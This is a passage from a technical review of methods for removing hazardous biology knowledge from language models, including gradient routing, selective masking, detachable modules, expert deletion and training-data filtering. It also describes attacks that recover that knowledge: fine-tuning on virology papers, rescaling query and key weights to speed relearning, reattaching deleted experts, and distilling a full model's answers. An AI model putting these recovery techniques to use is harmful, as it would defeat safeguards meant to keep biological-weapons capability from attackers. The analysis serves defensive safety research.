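The tilde marks the altered gradient. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, no learning signal from that example passes along that connection. The model still uses all of its weights to make predictions.

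Suppose a model outputs a + b, both weights start at zero, and a harmful example has a target output of 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight to 0.5, so deleting b removes only half of what the model learned. If the provider blocks the gradient to a on harmful examples, b has to move all the way to 1, and deleting b removes all of what the model learned.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-weight model trained from scratch on children's stories. The forbidden stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers. On chosen words in the forbidden stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra ones did most of the learning. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. The model got worse at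 those other stories too, and it got worse by more when they had routed the learning from more text to the extra neurons.

One experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 repair steps on web text and 20 steps on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology papers, but only 0.03 higher on web text. So the deletion removed something specific to biology, although training on two papers is a very small attack.

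### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes which gradients to block. The earlier method blocks them at the neurons' outputs, which distorts the signal that reaches lower layers. It also lets harmful text update the matrices that write to the residual stream. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then discards those for weights that shouldn't learn from a given training example.

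The provider reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the dangerous subject, then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the provider sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already learned to work without them by training on the safe text, which limits the damage.

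Shilov and colleagues ran their main test on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, about 2% of the layer's weights. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained a fourth model on all the articles and then applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on chosen subjects.

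They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. The last two columns show how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to match each one on other subjects:

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used | Training lost: general topics | Training lost: neighbouring sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
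| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 5–6% | 38% |

(The filtered models gained on general topics because they spent the saved training time on them.)

The 92 million tokens needed for relearning equal about two thirds of all the biology in the dataset. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues started retraining the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that matched the masked model's general ability, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

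### Harmful text that nobody labelled

Routing dangerous text to reserved weights and filtering it out of the training data both require a provider to label it, and filtering seems easier. The argument for routing is that labels are never complete. The whole model learns from any document a filter misses, whereas with routing, the reserved weights may absorb much of what the missed documents teach.

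Cloud and colleagues attribute absorption to the features for the subject that labelled examples build in the reserved part. Those features also respond to unlabelled text on the same subject and improve the model's predictions there, which reduces the error and leaves the rest of the model less to learn. In the a + b example, once b reaches 1, an unlabelled copy of the harmful example produces no error, and a stays at zero even though nothing blocks its gradient.

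There is decent evidence in small models that routing some of a subject to one part of a model draws related material there too. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The leaked share was smaller in larger models, though this model was the largest they tested. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than virology is from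 medicine.

### Modules that providers can detach

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each dangerous subject its own small MLP in every layer, next to a large core MLP that is always on. For an input h, the layer computes

E_core(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is present and 0 if it isn't. Text about virology switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half, in the main test). An 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider could detach any combination, giving 16 versions from one training run.

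Roland and colleagues measured what remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted the removed subjects equally well. With only half of the data labelled, that point was 60% of the way through training for the modular model and 85% for the filtered one. These figures partly reflect ordinary English and general science, which make up much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper. With all of the data labelled, the modular models stayed close to the filtered ones from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both lost more of the removed subjects as size increased. The relearning test was weak because it used only about half a million tokens per subject. The researchers expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the capability, as with filtered models.

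All of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished mixture-of-experts model instead. Their method, REX, works in three steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. Add a copy of each, and scale down the originals.
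2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and can't use the copies. Extra penalties steer hazardous text towards the copies.
3. Delete the copies, then apply RMU to the experts that remain.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
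|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with copies attached, which the developer then deletes | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% for Qwen, but only the developer can get that result, because only the developer has the copies to attach during fine-tuning. The last row shows what happens when anyone else downloads the public model and trains it. The training data for that row were ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed, so nobody was trying to restore the missing knowledge. In Qwen and Intern-S2, this training still brought the score back almost exactly to where deletion alone had left it. It apparently undid the RMU step but left the drop of about 20 points from deletion.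 RMU without deletion held up less well, and the same training brought Qwen back to 78.8%. These tests don't show how long the 20-point drop would survive training on biology.

General ability also fell. Qwen's MMLU score, for example, dropped from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, 57% to 75% of the MMLU drop came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. The loss therefore mostly affects people who want help with medicine or biology.

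### Filtering the training data

If a model is never trained on the dangerous material, no weights learn it directly and the provider has nothing to delete. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. They drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 papers on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of those terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. The other filter passed flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

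O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the same 24,000 papers, a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal states on harmful subjects.

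Filtering has practical disadvantages compared with detachable modules. A provider who wants a full version for vetted researchers has to train a second model. A broad filter also discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also just read it, so the model may add little. It could add more when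 the task is to combine many passages into a working plan, which multiple-choice questions don't test.

### Zero information and fast recovery

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content* that a model containing no information about dangerous material isn't necessarily slow to learn it. They measure this information as the mutual information I(D; Θ) between a harmful dataset D and the released weights Θ. If a filter removes all of D and the remaining data are independent of it, then I(D; Θ) = 0, by the data processing inequality.

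Their counterexample is a simpler version of the ab model, with a single relevant weight. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the forbidden answer Y is equal to X. The model outputs aX and its developer releases it with a = 0, having never trained it on the forbidden task. The output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about Y, and the weight reveals nothing about D. But the loss on any harmful example is

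½(a − 1)²,

whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers perfectly. A separate weight for useful tasks can keep its value throughout, so the attack costs no usefulness.

This rules out any general guarantee based on information alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly real filtered models relearn. The toy model recovers in one step because the input already contains the answer and only one number is missing. A language model that has never read how to culture a particular virus lacks many facts, most of which it can't infer from the question.

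Information can mislead in the other direction as well. Suppose a model with one weight θ sees a harmful example with label Y (+1 or −1), followed by n safe examples whose label is 0. With learning rate η, training ends at

θ = η(1 − η)ⁿY.

For η = 0.1 and n = 50, that is about 0.0005 times Y. The sign of θ still reveals the label exactly, but the model behaves almost as if it had never been trained on the example. Recovery also starts from a higher loss than if the harmful example had come last. In experiments with a 160-million-weight model, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

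### Rescaling queries and keys

Rosati and colleagues also tested O'Brien's models directly, using the rescaling that had sped up relearning in their BERT model. They multiplied all the query weights by α and divided all the key weights by α, which an attacker can do in one pass over the file. Like spectral deformation, this leaves every output unchanged but changes how the model trains. Because the query is α times as large, the gradient for the key is also α times as large, and each unit of change in the key moves the attention score α times as far. One training step therefore has α² times its former effect through the key weights and 1/α² times its former effect through the query weights. At α = 8, those factors are 64 and 1/64.

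They fine-tuned every weight of the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, and held back another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs after 293 updates, and the median number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60%:

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
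| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its training data had included all the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

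The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Training accuracy includes memorised answers, and on the held-out questions rescaling closed only 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model six points behind. With 100 held-out questions and three runs that differed only in the order of the examples, the remaining gap and some of the improvement could be noise. All the runs used plain gradient descent with one learning rate and one budget, and other optimisers may respond differently to rescaling. The experiment also did not include a search for a scaling that would speed up the unfiltered model, so the table compares a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model that was not rescaled.

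Another problem is that models can answer some WMDP-Bio questions using shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, about what the filtered model achieved on the held-out questions without rescaling. They used harder versions of the test to reduce such shortcuts. An attack that trains on the ordinary questions may partly teach a model how to take the test.

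The experiment shows that attackers can train a filtered model faster than its default settings suggest. O'Brien's 10,000-step attack would be more convincing if someone repeated it with rescaled weights and a range of learning rates.

### What the attacker has to supply

Leaving knowledge out differs from protecting refusal because the attacker needs something the model doesn't have. Removing refusals only produces a model that complies with requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill the dangerous ones. In the recovery bound, R(B) can be low for a small budget even when P is empty, because the attacker has to use the budget to supply the missing knowledge.

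Computing is probably the smaller part of the work of restoring a missing capability. O'Brien's fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which might cost around a hundred dollars to rent. The attacker also has to know which material matters, collect enough of it and check whether the model has learned it correctly. A competent group can do this for knowledge in published papers. It would be much harder for unpublished laboratory technique, although a model trained on public text may not have had much of that knowledge.

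Attackers can also try to obtain a detachable module and put it back. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the public Qwen model, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without further training. A provider who keeps such a module for authorised users therefore has to guard a fairly small file that would restore the capability in every public copy. Serving the full version through an interface would avoid handing out the file, but users could still collect the full version's answers and train the public version on them. With filtering, no such file exists unless the provider trains one separately.

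Leaving out weights also only works for capabilities that most users can do without. Virology is plausibly one, although a model without it would be less useful in medicine. Too many users need programming and persuasive writing for a provider to leave them out, even though programming skill also helps people write malware. A useful published model will therefore include both.
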